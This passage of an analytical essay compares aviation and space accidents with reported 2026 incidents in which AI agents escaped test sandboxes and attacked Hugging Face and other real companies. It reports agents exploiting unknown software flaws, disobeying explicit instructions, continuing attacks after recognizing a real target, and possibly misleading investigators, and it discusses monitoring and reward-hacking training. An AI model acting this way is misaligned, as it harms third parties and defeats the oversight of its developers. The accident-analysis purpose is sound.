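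The restart on 7 July closely resembles BOAC's decision to resume Comet flights in March 1954, when nobody yet knew the cause of the Elba accident. OpenAI knew more, since its staff had found and fixed the flaw that gave the agents control. But they treated the incident mainly as a software fault, even though the agents were likely to look for another way out. They waited two days, compared with BOAC's ten weeks, and no customers were waiting for the research model.

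Downer's idea of an epistemic accident partly excuses OpenAI, because the agents got out on 8 July through flaws that nobody knew about, not even JFrog, which makes the software. But less than two weeks earlier, OpenAI had watched agents find and use an unknown flaw in the same software, so it had a specific reason to expect another surprise. It could have kept the tests stopped, moved them to a network with no route to the internet, or assigned someone to watch them. Judged by the evidence available at the time, restarting the tests as OpenAI did looks like a defective decision.

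### Who chose the safeguards?

OpenAI designed the test environment and chose most of its weak points. To let agents install software, it gave them access to a shared internal service that could reach the internet. OpenAI reported that these controls balanced security against usefulness, based on how it understood the threat at the time. Flaws in JFrog's software and Hugging Face's servers also contributed, as did credentials that some Hugging Face users had left where anyone could find them.

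OpenAI had a good reason to switch off the filters that block cyberattacks, since it could not have measured the models' skills with them on. That reason doesn't apply to monitoring the agents' chain of thought, because monitoring does not stop an agent from attempting the task. OpenAI already monitored many of its training runs and most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not these tests. It later estimated that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

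OpenAI also tried giving the agents the instructions and surrounding software that its customers get. In early experiments, agents with this setup were over 100 times less likely to attack the systems around the test. Because the model was the same, this supports the view that OpenAI's choices about the test mattered a great deal. But the original instructions had already told the agents to use only the intended flaw, so they disobeyed clear limits as well as lacking extra ones.

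Only OpenAI has investigated most of these choices. It also set the scope of the independent inquiry by Wijk and colleagues, which left out how the behavior arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how the company responded. Fortune (2026) notes that the inquiry covered only the week of 7 to 13 July. Wijk and colleagues give 26 June as the official start, but nearly everything they read dates from 7 July or later. An inquiry with these limits will reveal much more about the agents than about the managers.

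OpenAI could remove confidential information from the investigators' report, although they state that it made no other undisclosed removals important to their conclusions. They also admit that worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future affected some of their drafting choices. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze it. That model had taken part in the attack, and they could not rule out that it misled them.

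### The tests run by Irregular

Irregular, an Israeli company with about 45 employees, tests AI models for their developers. In a typical test, it tells a model that it is in a safe environment and instructs it to carry out a cyberattack. According to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, a mistake in Irregular's settings gave models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta access to the internet, and they attacked real organizations.

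Anthropic gave the most detail. In late July it said it had reviewed 141,006 test runs after learning about the Hugging Face attack. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*, report that the break-ins dated back as far as April and that nobody had noticed them until the review. Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026) describes three incidents across six runs:

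- In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target, and reached a database of several hundred rows. Every run eventually came across evidence that the company was real, and every run continued. In two of them, Claude reasoned that the real company must be part of the test.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real computers. It considered whether it was on the real internet and concluded that it was not.
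- An internal research model could not reach its target, so it searched about 9,000 other systems and broke into one company's application.

According to *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026), Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with Irregular, which had left the machines connected while the models were told they were offline. In September, Anthropic raised its total to four incidents and seven runs. On 4 August, OpenAI disclosed its own Irregular case, in which a model also attacked a website that shared its name with a fictional target. The same week, Meta confirmed that Irregular was involved in its incident.

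| Incident | Who set up the test | Connection to the internet | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI | Blocked, but agents got around the block | Habits learned in training, missing safeguards, slow response to warnings |
| OpenAI's other case | Irregular | Left open by mistake | Error in the test settings |
| Anthropic | Irregular | Left open by mistake | "Misunderstanding" with Irregular |
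| Meta | Irregular | Left open by mistake | Error in the test settings, according to Irregular |

In the Hugging Face case, agents broke out of their sandboxes, and many knew they were attacking an outside company. In Irregular's tests, by contrast, the connection to outside systems was already open, and the testers had told the models that everything they could reach was part of the exercise. A human security tester given the wrong address might also attack the wrong company. The testers' mistake explains most of what happened until the model saw evidence that the target was real, but the model's training probably explains more of why it then carried on.

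The companies involved have a stake in who gets the blame. Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, acknowledged the error but said the models made things worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, thought many security experts would see Anthropic's failure as "sloppy". He said an ordinary security firm that made similar mistakes could face lawsuits. Effort's *A Single Firm is Behind OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta Hacking Scandals* (2026), a hostile article, holds Irregular responsible for all three companies' hacking. It is wrong about the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI ran that test itself.

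### A common cause in training or in management?

Models from at least three companies attacked outside systems within a few months, which suggests a common cause. The cause could be technical, since developers now train models on tens of thousands of automatically scored exercises, and a model that finds a shortcut may get the reward. Wijk and colleagues also mention reports that other companies' agents improvised message boards, which a mistake made only at OpenAI could not explain. The common cause could equally be organizational. Three of the four cases in the table involved the same contractor, and in both kinds of test the models sometimes faced tasks they could not complete. All three developers are also in the same race, and according to Financiarul's summary, safety checks in that race conflict with release deadlines.

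Experiments could help to separate the effects of the models' training from those of the tests' design. Investigators could give every company's models the same tests with simulated targets. They could run each model 1,000 times with solvable tasks, clear limits and close monitoring, and 1,000 times with impossible tasks and an unguarded connection. If the models broke the limits about equally often under both conditions, their training would be the better explanation. If they did so only under the second, the design of the tests would matter more. OpenAI's comparison of the two sets of instructions is a small version of this experiment, but it covers only OpenAI's models.

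Investigators would also need to vary the training. According to The Decoder, METR proposes that a full investigation ask whether misbehavior can be traced to particular training runs and whether the developer's planned remedy would address the cause. Financiarul describes an Anthropic experiment that comes close to this kind of test. Researchers repeatedly rewarded a model for using known loopholes in its tasks. The model then became more willing to break rules in new simulations, and in one cyber exercise it attacked systems outside its assignment to get the answers. This is good evidence that such rewards can produce the behavior, but it doesn't show how much they contributed to any of the real incidents.

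Testing the organizational explanation would require comparing companies that manage these tests differently. It would help to know whether models from Irregular's other clients attacked anyone, and whether developers that monitored their tests closely had fewer incidents. Irregular told Martin that its three known cases were "the exact same evaluation-environment issue", but declined to say whether other clients were affected.

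The four cases don't show whether the break-ins came from how the models were trained or how they were tested, because all four involved models trained in broadly similar ways and tests with serious weaknesses. None shows what a differently trained model would have done in the same test, or what the same model would have done in a well-run one.

The companies also chose what to report, and they mostly reported tests in which something had gone wrong. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, but most of the 141,006 may never have come within reach of a real target. It would be more useful to know how many did, and in how many of those Claude stopped. Gregory Allen, a former official at the US Department of Defense, said that Anthropic found the break-ins "because they started looking for them". Fortune's October article, as summarized by Financiarul, reported more than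 100 such incidents, some involving US government websites, so the best-documented cases are probably a small and unrepresentative share.

The evidence had not improved much by November. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026), published on 5 November, still relied on the two August reports for its account of the Hugging Face attack. It repeated the investigators' warnings that some records were missing and that they had used AI to analyze the rest.

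### What the companies did next

OpenAI acted on both explanations, starting with the test environment. On 20 July it blocked ExploitGym from running and cut the sandboxes' connections to the internet. By 23 July it had shut down nearly all work involving the research model's family, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the model and others derived from it. In August it paused reinforcement learning for its latest models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold when it published its findings on 26 August.

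The order of these steps is weak evidence of which cause OpenAI thought more important, because a company can cut a network connection much faster than it can retrain a model. The cost of each step is better evidence. OpenAI said that this work had brought significant costs and delays to its research, which suggests that it did not blame only a faulty sandbox. But a pause gives staff time to fix either problem, so its cost doesn't show which one OpenAI blamed more. CyberScoop (2026) reports that OpenAI considered the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. Alignment and security are both technical categories, but the company also listed weaknesses in its response to early warnings as a contributing factor.

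The changes to how staff respond are the clearest sign that OpenAI accepted part of the organizational explanation. In June, the staff on call had let a test continue because they saw no need to stop it. Under the new rules, when monitors raise one of the most severe alerts, responders are expected to pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company also promised to clarify who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it, which would matter if it faced another decision like the one on 7 July. In training, it now rewards models for recognizing that a task is broken, asking for help or stopping safely.

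Anthropic first responded by auditing its past tests, treating the problem mainly as one of internet access. Its experiment with loopholes shows that its researchers also take the training explanation seriously, and it later postponed some pre-training. Irregular published its own account on 14 August, listing fixes to its test settings but not the total number of attacks. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, complained of "marketing spin" and said the wording made several break-ins sound like one.

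OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra at the end of September, and Financiarul reports that by mid-October the company had also suspended the training of its most advanced systems. A second suspension so soon after the first suggests that OpenAI no longer thought the new sandboxes, monitoring and training it introduced in August were enough.

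## Whether "technical or organizational" is a false choice

OpenAI responded to the break-ins of 2026 by changing both its models' training and its staff's procedures. That makes it natural to doubt whether an accident has to be either technical or organizational. A false dichotomy is a choice that presents two options as if exactly one had to be right, when that is not so. "Technical or organizational" could be a false dichotomy in three ways:

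- Both may be true of the same accident.
- Neither may be true, because the accident had some other kind of cause.
- They may be two descriptions of one event.

### Both, neither, or one event described twice

An accident can have both technical and organizational causes. G-ALYP broke up off Elba because its cabin cracked and because BOAC was flying it. But this is close to the triviality objection, since somebody decided to put into service any machine that hurts people there. If an organizational cause has to be a defective decision, an accident can have either kind of cause without the other. Lord Cohen found that the Comet's cabin had cracked and that nobody was at fault. The ferry at Zeebrugge capsized after its crew sailed with the bow doors open, and no part of it had to break for that to happen. An investigator who has found one kind of cause therefore still doesn't know whether the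 other is present.

Some causes of accidents are neither technical nor organizational, such as storms, sabotage and the operator errors that give the human age its name. Adding categories would cover most of these. The belief that a strong cabin could not fail from fatigue is harder to classify. It came from a gap in knowledge that de Havilland shared with the regulator and almost its whole profession, so it was neither a property of the metal nor a feature of how the company ran its business. Calling it technical or organizational would wrongly suggest that the company needed better aluminium or better managers.

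The idea that two apparent causes may be one event described in two ways is familiar in law. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, a motorist drives a Mercedes at sixty miles an hour through a built-up area. His speed and the make of his car can both be used to describe the act correctly, but only his speed helps someone suing him for negligence.

Some causes of AI failures are both technical and organizational. An engineer might call the American healthcare model's use of past costs its target, and a manager might call it a product decision, but both would be describing the same choice. OpenAI's new reward signal for GPT-4o is another example, and there is little to gain from arguing over whether it was a technical or an organizational cause.

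But a release decision and a hidden defect are different events. De Havilland chose the shape of the Comet's window corners before BOAC sold any tickets, and the cracks grew later. BOAC could have flown Comets with sound cabins, or kept the flawed ones on the ground. So the claim is true of many design and training choices, but it doesn't apply to the release decisions that the reply is about.

### The loss of the space shuttle Columbia

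The space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its crew. Warwick, a reporter for FlightGlobal, wrote that investigators named both a physical and an organizational cause. The physical cause was a piece of insulating foam that came off the external tank after lift-off and breached the shuttle's heat protection. The organizational cause, according to the investigation board's chairman, Hal Gehman, was NASA's loss of "its system of checks and balances".

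The full statement of the organizational cause in the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) is much longer. It lists the compromises NASA made to get the shuttle approved, tight budgets, schedule pressure, and the mistake of treating the shuttle as a proven vehicle when it was still in development. It also lists NASA's reliance on past success instead of testing to find out why parts did not perform as specified, and the lack of an agreed national vision, which NASA's managers could hardly have supplied by themselves. "Organizational" is broad enough here to cover national politics as well as management.

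Much of the evidence for the organizational cause predates the accident. The commission that investigated the 1986 loss of Challenger told NASA to create a safety office with direct authority throughout the agency. NASA created the office without that authority, and its safety staff were still funded by the programs they were supposed to check. Government auditors pointed this out in 1990. In 1999 a review team found that the shuttle program was using earlier successes to justify accepting more risk. In 2002 a task force found that NASA still had no truly independent safety body with the power to halt a mission.

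The same weaknesses appeared during Columbia's last flight. The engineers studying the foam strike had little direct connection to the managers running the mission, and the Board thought this was the most compelling reason for the poor communication about the debris.

The Board concluded that NASA's culture and structure "had as much to do with this accident" as the foam. Its press release, in Universe Today's *Columbia Accident Report Released*, says that the two kinds of cause "played an equal role". This seems hard to measure, because foam and culture have no common unit. If the Board meant only that the accident depended on both, it also depended on many other conditions that nobody would call equal causes.

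A better reading is that NASA had to take technical and organizational causes equally seriously when deciding what to change. The Board warned that many inquiries identify the part that broke and the person closest to it. People then fix the part, replace or retrain the person, and wrongly believe they have solved the underlying problem.

The Board identified both technical and organizational causes and stated them separately. Its 29 recommendations addressed both, and NASA was to carry out 15 of them before the shuttle flew again. The Columbia report is therefore good evidence that an accident can have both kinds of cause, but it does not support the idea that the distinction is meaningless.

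### How people pick out "the" cause

Philosophers use the term "causal selection" for singling out one of an event's many causes. John Stuart Mill, writing in the nineteenth century, thought that we had no right to do this, because the real cause of an event is the whole set of conditions that produced it. David Lewis, who analysed causation in terms of what would have happened without the cause, dismissed the practice in 1973 as "invidious discrimination".

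Bebb and Beebee, in *Causal selection and egalitarianism*, call this kind of view egalitarian. If an event's causes are everything it depended on, the causes of an email include the electricity flowing to the laptop as well as the author pressing "send". On this view, the causes of every accident with a machine in service include a decision, but also the properties of the metal and the presence of air.

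H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, who wrote *Causation in the Law*, thought that people and courts choose among these conditions in the same systematic way. Lipton (1992) summarizes their account in *Causation Outside the Law*. We count voluntary human acts and abnormal conditions as the causes of an event, out of all the conditions it depended on. When an arsonist burns down a house, we name the arsonist and ignore the oxygen, because houses normally contain oxygen. If a fire breaks out in a laboratory that should have been free of oxygen, we name the oxygen.

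In their account, a later event can also stop an earlier act from counting as the cause. If someone throws a lighted cigarette into bracken and a stranger deliberately pours petrol on the dying flames, the stranger caused the resulting forest fire. A condition that already exists when a person acts doesn't have this effect. If a careless driver runs over a man already injured by a falling tree, and the man dies, the driver killed him, even if he would have survived without the earlier injury. But if the tree falls on him afterwards, on the way to hospital, the driver did not kill him.

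This supports the reply. The flaw in the Comet's cabin existed before any passenger boarded, like the tree that fell before the collision, so it doesn't stop the decision to carry passengers from being a cause. An airline that sends out a sound aircraft, which then meets a freak gust, could argue much more plausibly that its decision was not the cause.

Lipton thinks a cause doesn't have to be abnormal, since pneumonia is a common cause of death among old people. He proposes that a cause must make the event significantly more likely. Suppose a driver speeds, slows down, and later collides with a lorry at a junction. If he hadn't been speeding, he would have reached the junction at a different moment and missed the lorry. But the speeding did not make a collision at that junction any more likely, so by this test it was not a cause.

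This makes the reply less trivial. BOAC's choice of departure time on 10 January 1954 is like the early speeding, but its decision to carry passengers in a cabin that was about to fail is not.

#### Norms and the choice of cause

Hitchcock and Knobe (2009) argue in *Cause and Norm* that people judge what is abnormal by several kinds of norm, including what usually happens, what people ought to do and how a thing should work. In one experiment, people read about a receptionist who keeps pens on her desk. Administrative assistants are allowed to take them. Professors often take them too, although they aren't allowed to. One morning an assistant and Professor Smith both take pens, and the receptionist later has none left to write down an important message. On a scale from 1 to 7, people's average agreement that Professor Smith caused the problem was 5.2, compared with 2.8 for the assistant,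 although the problem depended on both.

An experiment with animated balls, described in Woodward's *What Explains Causal Selection?*, makes it less likely that these people were only expressing blame, since nobody blames a ball. In one version, two balls both had to get past barriers to push a third through a gate. When both got through, people overwhelmingly said that the third ball moved because of the ball that the barrier usually stopped. Here people chose an event as the cause only because it was rare.

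If norms influence which causes people pick, the three ages may partly reflect a change in norms. A cracked part has always violated a norm, because parts are supposed to hold. Poor safety management violated far fewer norms in 1954 than in 2009, when Haddon-Cave could judge those responsible for the Nimrod against a duty to prepare a safety case. An investigator in 2009 would therefore have been more likely than one in 1954 to see the same decision as abnormal, and so as a cause. This is a conjecture, because the experiments tested people with short stories and animations, and experienced investigators may resist the effect.

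Norms may influence which causes we mention without affecting what caused what. McDonald (2024), in *Norms in Actual Causation*, accepts that people single out violations of norms, but argues that the evidence better supports an account in which causation itself doesn't depend on norms. On that view, the loss of G-ALYP depended on de Havilland's choice of tests, whether or not anyone in 1954 thought that choice worth mentioning.

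#### Causes as things one could change

James Woodward, a philosopher of science, explains causes in terms of interventions, which are changes that somebody makes, or could in principle make, to one factor from outside. *Collingwood and Manipulability-based Approaches to Causation* (Popa, 2016) quotes his 2003 definition of a direct cause. Roughly, X is a direct cause of Y if an intervention on X would change Y, or the probability of Y, while all other factors on a given list stay fixed.

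The causes an investigator can find depend on which factors they list. If an investigator of the Comet lists only the thickness of the skin, the rivet holes and the cabin pressure, no decision can appear among the causes. If another also lists the missing fatigue test and the release of the aircraft, the missing test is an indirect cause, because it affects the accident only through the release. Both investigators may be right about every factor they list. This is a more precise version of the finding that investigators' manuals influence which causes they report.

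Interventions may also explain why causal selection is useful. On one account that Woodward discusses, people select the factor that would be best to change. Hitchcock and Knobe give the example of a student who fails a test. She would have avoided the bad grade if a lion had eaten her teacher, or if she had drunk less the night before, but only the drinking is worth thinking about. Similarly, the Comet accidents would not have happened if nobody had ever flown a Comet, but it is much more useful to think about a fatigue test on a fresh cabin.

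### Different questions about the same accident

Lipton's other condition is that a cause must make the difference between what happened and some particular alternative. When we ask why something happened, we often mean why it happened rather than something else, even if we don't mention the alternative. Suppose India has a famine after a drought, and its government has not built up food reserves. The drought explains why the famine came this year and not in other years. The lack of reserves explains why it came to India and not to countries that had reserves. Both explanations are correct because they answer different questions.

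The same is true of the Comet accidents. The decision to put Comets into service can't explain why G-ALYP broke up after 1,290 flights when G-ALYU lasted for 3,060, because BOAC had put both aircraft into service. The explanation has to lie in the differences between the two cabins and the loads they had borne.

BOAC was flying passengers on G-ALYP because the people responsible believed that their tests had ruled out fatigue. The state of the aircraft's rivet holes doesn't explain why it was in service, because nobody knew that the holes mattered.

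People can partly get the answer they want by choosing the question, but the question doesn't decide whether the answer is correct. Suppose we ask why the Comet's cabin cracked so early, when earlier airliners had given no warning of this. Its higher cabin pressure is a much better answer than carelessness by de Havilland, which a supporter of the reply may want to blame. The cabin exceeded the strength rules, so there is no evidence that de Havilland was more careless than other manufacturers. The company did accept the higher pressure when it decided to build a jet.

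Some questions have neither a technical nor an organizational answer. A few of OpenAI's agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, while most copies of the same model took part. Neither the test's design nor a general defect in the model explains why those few refused.

The two sides in the dispute over the technical age are partly asking different questions. People who defend the three ages usually want to know why early machines broke so often, while supporters of the reply want to know why people were inside them. Either side can be right about its own question without showing that the other question is unimportant.

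### What percentage was organizational?

Suppose that 100 accidents each needed both a hidden defect and a release without a certain test. The test would have caught 80% of such defects, and the developers would have fixed any defect it caught. Removing all the defects would have prevented all 100 accidents, and running the test would have prevented 80. So defects account for 100% of the accidents and untested releases for 80%. These shares add up to 180% because either change alone would have prevented the same 80 accidents.

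Neither figure is wrong. They add up to more than 100% because 80 of the accidents count twice, since either step would have prevented them. To make the shares add up to 100%, someone has to decide how to credit those 80, and there are several ways to do it:

| How to count | Share for the defects | Share for the untested releases |
|---|---|---|
| Everything each step would have prevented alone | 100% | 80% |
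| Run the test first, then remove the remaining defects | 20% | 80% |
| Remove the defects first, then run the test | 100% | 0% |
| Average of the two orders | 60% | 40% |

The average may be a reasonable way to share credit, but it adds no information about the accidents. It would be clearest to report that 20 of the accidents could have been prevented only by removing the defect and 80 by either step. Crystal Eastman did something similar in 1910 when she gave a separate figure for deaths that were the fault of both sides.

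The 80% share for untested releases also depends on how good the test is. If the test caught only 10 in 100 defects, the share would fall to 10%, even though the managers had behaved the same way. If no existing test could find the defect, the share would be zero. How much of an accident is "organizational" can therefore depend on a technical fact.

Percentages make sense when the causes work separately. If 60 accidents came only from cracked parts and another 40 only from exhausted crews, removing the first cause would prevent 60% of the accidents and removing the second would prevent 40%. Percentages can also make sense when several causes add to one harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions legal theorists who think that a cause can contribute to a greater or lesser extent, and notes that this view is especially attractive when several fires or pollutants merge. A court could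 divide the damage to a river by the tons of poison that each factory released, but a crack and a decision to fly can't be added together in this way.

James Reason's figures for the American nuclear industry show the same problem in real data. His percentages are shares of the 387 root causes that analysts listed in 180 reports, and they don't show how many events any particular change would have prevented. Design deficiencies made up 33% of the causes, or about 128. If each had belonged to a different event and had been necessary for it, better design would have prevented up to 71% of the events. Human performance problems made up 52% of the causes, or about 201, which is enough for every event to have had one.

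### Predicting the next accident

Most accidents have both technical and organizational causes, but the distinction still matters, partly because it affects where to expect the next accident. A fault in the machine should lead to accidents in other machines of the same design, whoever runs them, while a fault in the organization should lead to more accidents at that organization, possibly with different equipment.

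The Comet fits a technical prediction well. G-ALYY probably failed in the same way as G-ALYP, even though it was on charter to South African Airways, not on a BOAC service, when it broke up near Naples.

NASA's two shuttle losses fit the prediction that organizational causes, if left unfixed, can lead to another accident through a different part. A rubber seal destroyed Challenger and a piece of foam destroyed Columbia, so a perfect new seal would not have saved Columbia. Without knowing which part would fail next, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that the causes of the institutional failure behind Challenger remained unfixed, and that unless NASA dealt with them, "the scene is set for another accident".

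Such predictions should be treated with caution. The two shuttle accidents were seventeen years apart, and for most of that time NASA had the same weaknesses and lost no shuttle, so the weaknesses were a poor guide to when an accident would happen. Expert judgments of the organization also varied. In 1996 NASA's safety advisory panel concluded that handing much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor had not created unacceptable risks. Three years later, the review team found that the wish to cut costs was eroding the program's ability to manage risk.

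Woodward's example of malnutrition helps explain when an organizational prediction is likely to be useful. Malnutrition weakens the immune system, so any one of many infections can kill. If one infection had not arrived, another probably would have. Doctors and coroners usually write the infection on the death certificate, while a public health researcher might name the malnutrition, and Woodward thinks there is much to be said for the researcher's choice.

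Almost any defect can turn into an accident in a badly run organization, but some defects, like the one in the Comet's cabin, are serious enough to cause accidents in well-run organizations too. De Havilland and BOAC were reasonably well run by the standards of the day, and the cabins cracked anyway.

### Choosing whom to hold responsible

The distinction also matters for responsibility, though less directly than people often assume, because the best explanation of an accident doesn't automatically determine who is responsible for it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the word "cause" has at least three uses: predicting what will happen, explaining what did happen, and establishing how far someone is responsible for it.

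In modern law, only people and bodies such as companies and states can be held responsible for an accident, not a window corner or, for now, an AI model. Finding that an accident was purely technical might therefore seem to leave the victims with no one to hold to account, which gives people a motive to look for an organizational cause whether or not there was one.

The law often has a better solution, which is to hold people responsible for harm they did not cause. An employer may have to answer for what an employee does at work, or an owner for a dangerous dog, whether or not they behaved badly. Some legal theorists would go further and place responsibility on whoever could have avoided the loss most cheaply. A legislature could use either approach to make a manufacturer pay for hidden defects, so that victims would be compensated without anyone having to prove bad management.

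Courts don't need to settle the percentages either. In most legal contexts, someone who was only one of the causes of a harm can be responsible for all of it. But the conduct must also be of a kind that the law forbids or treats as a source of liability.

Whether a cause was technical or organizational matters much more when someone wants to punish or dismiss a manager, because doing so requires evidence that the manager's own decision was faulty.

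### Cases near each end

Two questions help place an accident on the range from technical to organizational. Would the same machine have caused the accident in an organization better run by the standards of the time? Would the same organization have had an accident with a sound machine? The answers below are judgments, and some are far from certain.

| Accident | Same machine, better-run organization | Sound machine, same organization |
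|---|---|---|
| Comet off Elba | Probably the same accident | Probably no accident |
| Columbia | Perhaps no accident | By the Board's reasoning, another accident in time |
| Claude's attack on a company that shared a fictional target's name | Probably no accident, because the network would have been closed | Perhaps no accident, if a more cautious model had stopped |
| Zeebrugge ferry | Probably no accident | Probably the same accident, since no part had to break |

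The loss of the Comet off Elba is close to the technical end, because few competent engineers of the time would have insisted on testing a fresh cabin before the first passengers flew.

An AI model that behaves well only because it recognizes that it is being tested could be a similar case, although its developer, unlike de Havilland, would know that the test might be misleading. Even under good management, the defect would persist until somebody found a test the model could not recognize.

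Zeebrugge is close to the organizational end, since better steel would not have helped. The Irregular cases are less clear. The open network points strongly to the organization, but a different model might have stopped after encountering evidence that its target was real.

Where an accident falls between technical and organizational can also depend on what people knew at the time. The Comets lost off Elba and near Naples had the same cabin design, but the Naples accident belongs nearer the organizational end because BOAC and the minister knew the first loss was unexplained when they resumed flights.

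## What each explanation would have changed

One way to judge an explanation of an accident is to ask what people would change if they believed it, and whether that change would have prevented the accident. Someone who blames the Comet's cabin will want a stronger cabin or a better test of it, while someone who blames the people who decided to put the aircraft into service will want to change who makes that decision or what they have to find out first.

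### What changed after the Comet accidents

Lord Cohen blamed nobody, but his inquiry led to changes in engineering and procedure. According to the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation, he recommended that manufacturers calculate the stresses in a pressure cabin more fully and check the results with strain gauges throughout the structure. He also wanted research into how a single heavy load affects metal's later behaviour, because ignorance of this had helped make de Havilland's 1953 test misleading.

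The Air Registration Board acted before his verdict. On 12 November 1954, during the hearings, the government's lawyer announced that the Board would require tank tests of complete cabins, at least until engineers understood fatigue much better. Manufacturers would have to supply at least two airframes of each new type, one for strength tests and one for fatigue tests. The Board also planned to add at least one eminent scientist to its council. In July 1956 a revised British requirement ruled out de Havilland's 1953 shortcut. As the FAA quotes it, the fatigue test had to use a complete cabin "which has not been used previously for strength test work".

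De Havilland promised thicker metal in the cabin and redesigned windows. In a plain cylinder, making the skin a third thicker reduces the stress by a quarter. If nothing else had changed, that would have lowered the stress at the window corner from 43,000 lb per square inch to about 32,000. The company wanted the stress low enough that a rivet hole or an accidental crack would no longer be dangerous. It also said it would approve a crack repair only if the repaired part would be as strong and last as long as one that had never cracked.

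Boeing and other manufacturers used a remedy that Lord Cohen had not recommended. De Havilland had given the Comet a "safe life", a number of flights during which no important part should fail. Boeing made the 707 "fail-safe", with spare load paths and features that stop or divert cracks. Today's rules combine the two approaches in "damage tolerance", which requires an aircraft to stay safe with specified damage until the next inspection, so engineers depend less on predicting when a crack will start. But fail-safe structures are often heavier or more complex, and flight 243 showed that many small cracks together can make them fail.

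The flight engineer on G-ALYP did not hold a valid licence, so BOAC overhauled its system for renewing licences. This was worth fixing, but Lord Cohen found that the invalid licence had not contributed to the accident. Investigators who look hard at any organization will probably find something to improve, so an improvement is not evidence of what caused the accident.

### Would the changes have saved the two aircraft?

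Testing a fresh, complete cabin before May 1952 would very probably have saved both aircraft. Strain gauges might have done so too, because a reading above 40,000 pounds per square inch would have contradicted de Havilland's belief that the stress near the windows was less than half the metal's breaking strength. But when Farnborough produced such a figure in 1954, the company at first called it unreliable. A thicker skin would also have helped, but de Havilland thought the cabin was already stronger than necessary, so it had no reason to accept the extra weight.

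The organizational changes would have been much less likely to prevent the accident off Elba. New scientists on the Board's council would probably have believed, like nearly every other expert, that a strong cabin was safe from fatigue. Fuller use of Farnborough would have helped only if somebody had asked its engineers about the cabin. Until April 1954 their work on the Comet was mainly advisory and dealt only with the wings. Independent inspectors, whom Lord Cohen decided against, would have had the same stress figures and would probably have approved the same repairs to the cracks in G-ALYP's roof.

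An organizational remedy would have done the most to prevent the accident near Naples. A rule against carrying passengers until somebody had explained the first loss would have kept G-ALYY on the ground. Lord Cohen had considered the decision to resume flights only as a question of blame, and he recommended no such rule. His report on Naples added nothing to the recommendations he had made after Elba.

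A strict rule against flying a type until its losses were explained would have grounded the Avro Tudor for good, because nobody ever explained the two Tudor losses. A workable version might keep the aircraft on the ground until investigators have examined the wreckage they can reach and somebody outside the company has reviewed its main tests.

### Safety cases before training runs

The safety case is the nearest equivalent for AI to the British requirement of 1956, though a safety case failed to expose the Nimrod's fire risk. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context, so it has to explain why the evidence supports the claim.

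In 1953 de Havilland would have claimed that the cabin could last 10,000 flights and cited as evidence the section that survived 18,000 pressurizations. To connect the two, the company would have had to state that this section behaved like the cabins in service, and anyone defending that statement would have had to discuss the earlier overloading. Harper had already considered the overloading and decided it didn't matter, so the main benefit would have been that someone else could read his reasoning and object.

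OpenAI proposed something similar on 28 September 2026, eight days after an agent in training had reached the internet. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that the most advanced reinforcement learning runs should require structured safety documentation before they continue. It treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star", because each generation of models brings new abilities, which make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

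Most of the procedure is organizational. According to 卜's report on a Chinese financial news site, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, someone from another team looks for holes in the safety case and writes a dissent report with an independent view of the risk. The training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any of them can veto the run. This is stricter than OpenAI's 2025 framework for releases, under which the safety committee only advises. The leaders of a training run are also directly responsible for its safety case, and this counts in their performance reviews.

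Such a procedure would probably have stopped the tests that OpenAI restarted on 7 July 2026, four days before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Anyone writing a dissent report would have had good reason to ask about the message board that staff had found in June, and could have learned about it from colleagues without running a new test. The guidelines also require a plan for pausing every affected run when a discovery, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case.

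Another part of the guidelines, which requires training to pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, would have made no difference. On 27 June the staff responded to the alert and advised that the test could go on.

The Indian Express also notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of models inside the company or their release to the public. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, so a literal reader might have exempted them. The flattery in the GPT-4o update did come from reinforcement learning, but the guidelines are mostly about cheating, escapes and disobedience, and a safety case could have covered all of these without mentioning flattery. OpenAI's November policy closes part of this gap by requiring a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use and another before release.

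### Changes to the models and their surroundings

The first technical remedies are changes to training. OpenAI's guidelines call for AI agents and human reviewers to look for faulty training tasks that reward cheating, and for adjustments to the automatic graders. If such rewards helped to cause the July attack, removing them would have made it less likely, but nobody has measured by how much. After a serious incident, the guidelines also call for ablation experiments, in which researchers remove one suspected cause from the training and see whether the behavior disappears. Without such an experiment, OpenAI can't tell how much its new training rules help.

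A second remedy is to keep models off the internet. In October OpenAI said it would train its most advanced models on stored copies of web pages and simulated websites. Anthropic had begun restricting its newest models two weeks earlier, according to the Greek technology site InfoCom. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out through a shared service connected to the internet, so cutting off the whole computing cluster would very probably have stopped them. It could also be expensive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, had warned that separating data centres from the internet would in effect mean moving research teams into them, and he doubted it was worthwhile for a company acting alone.

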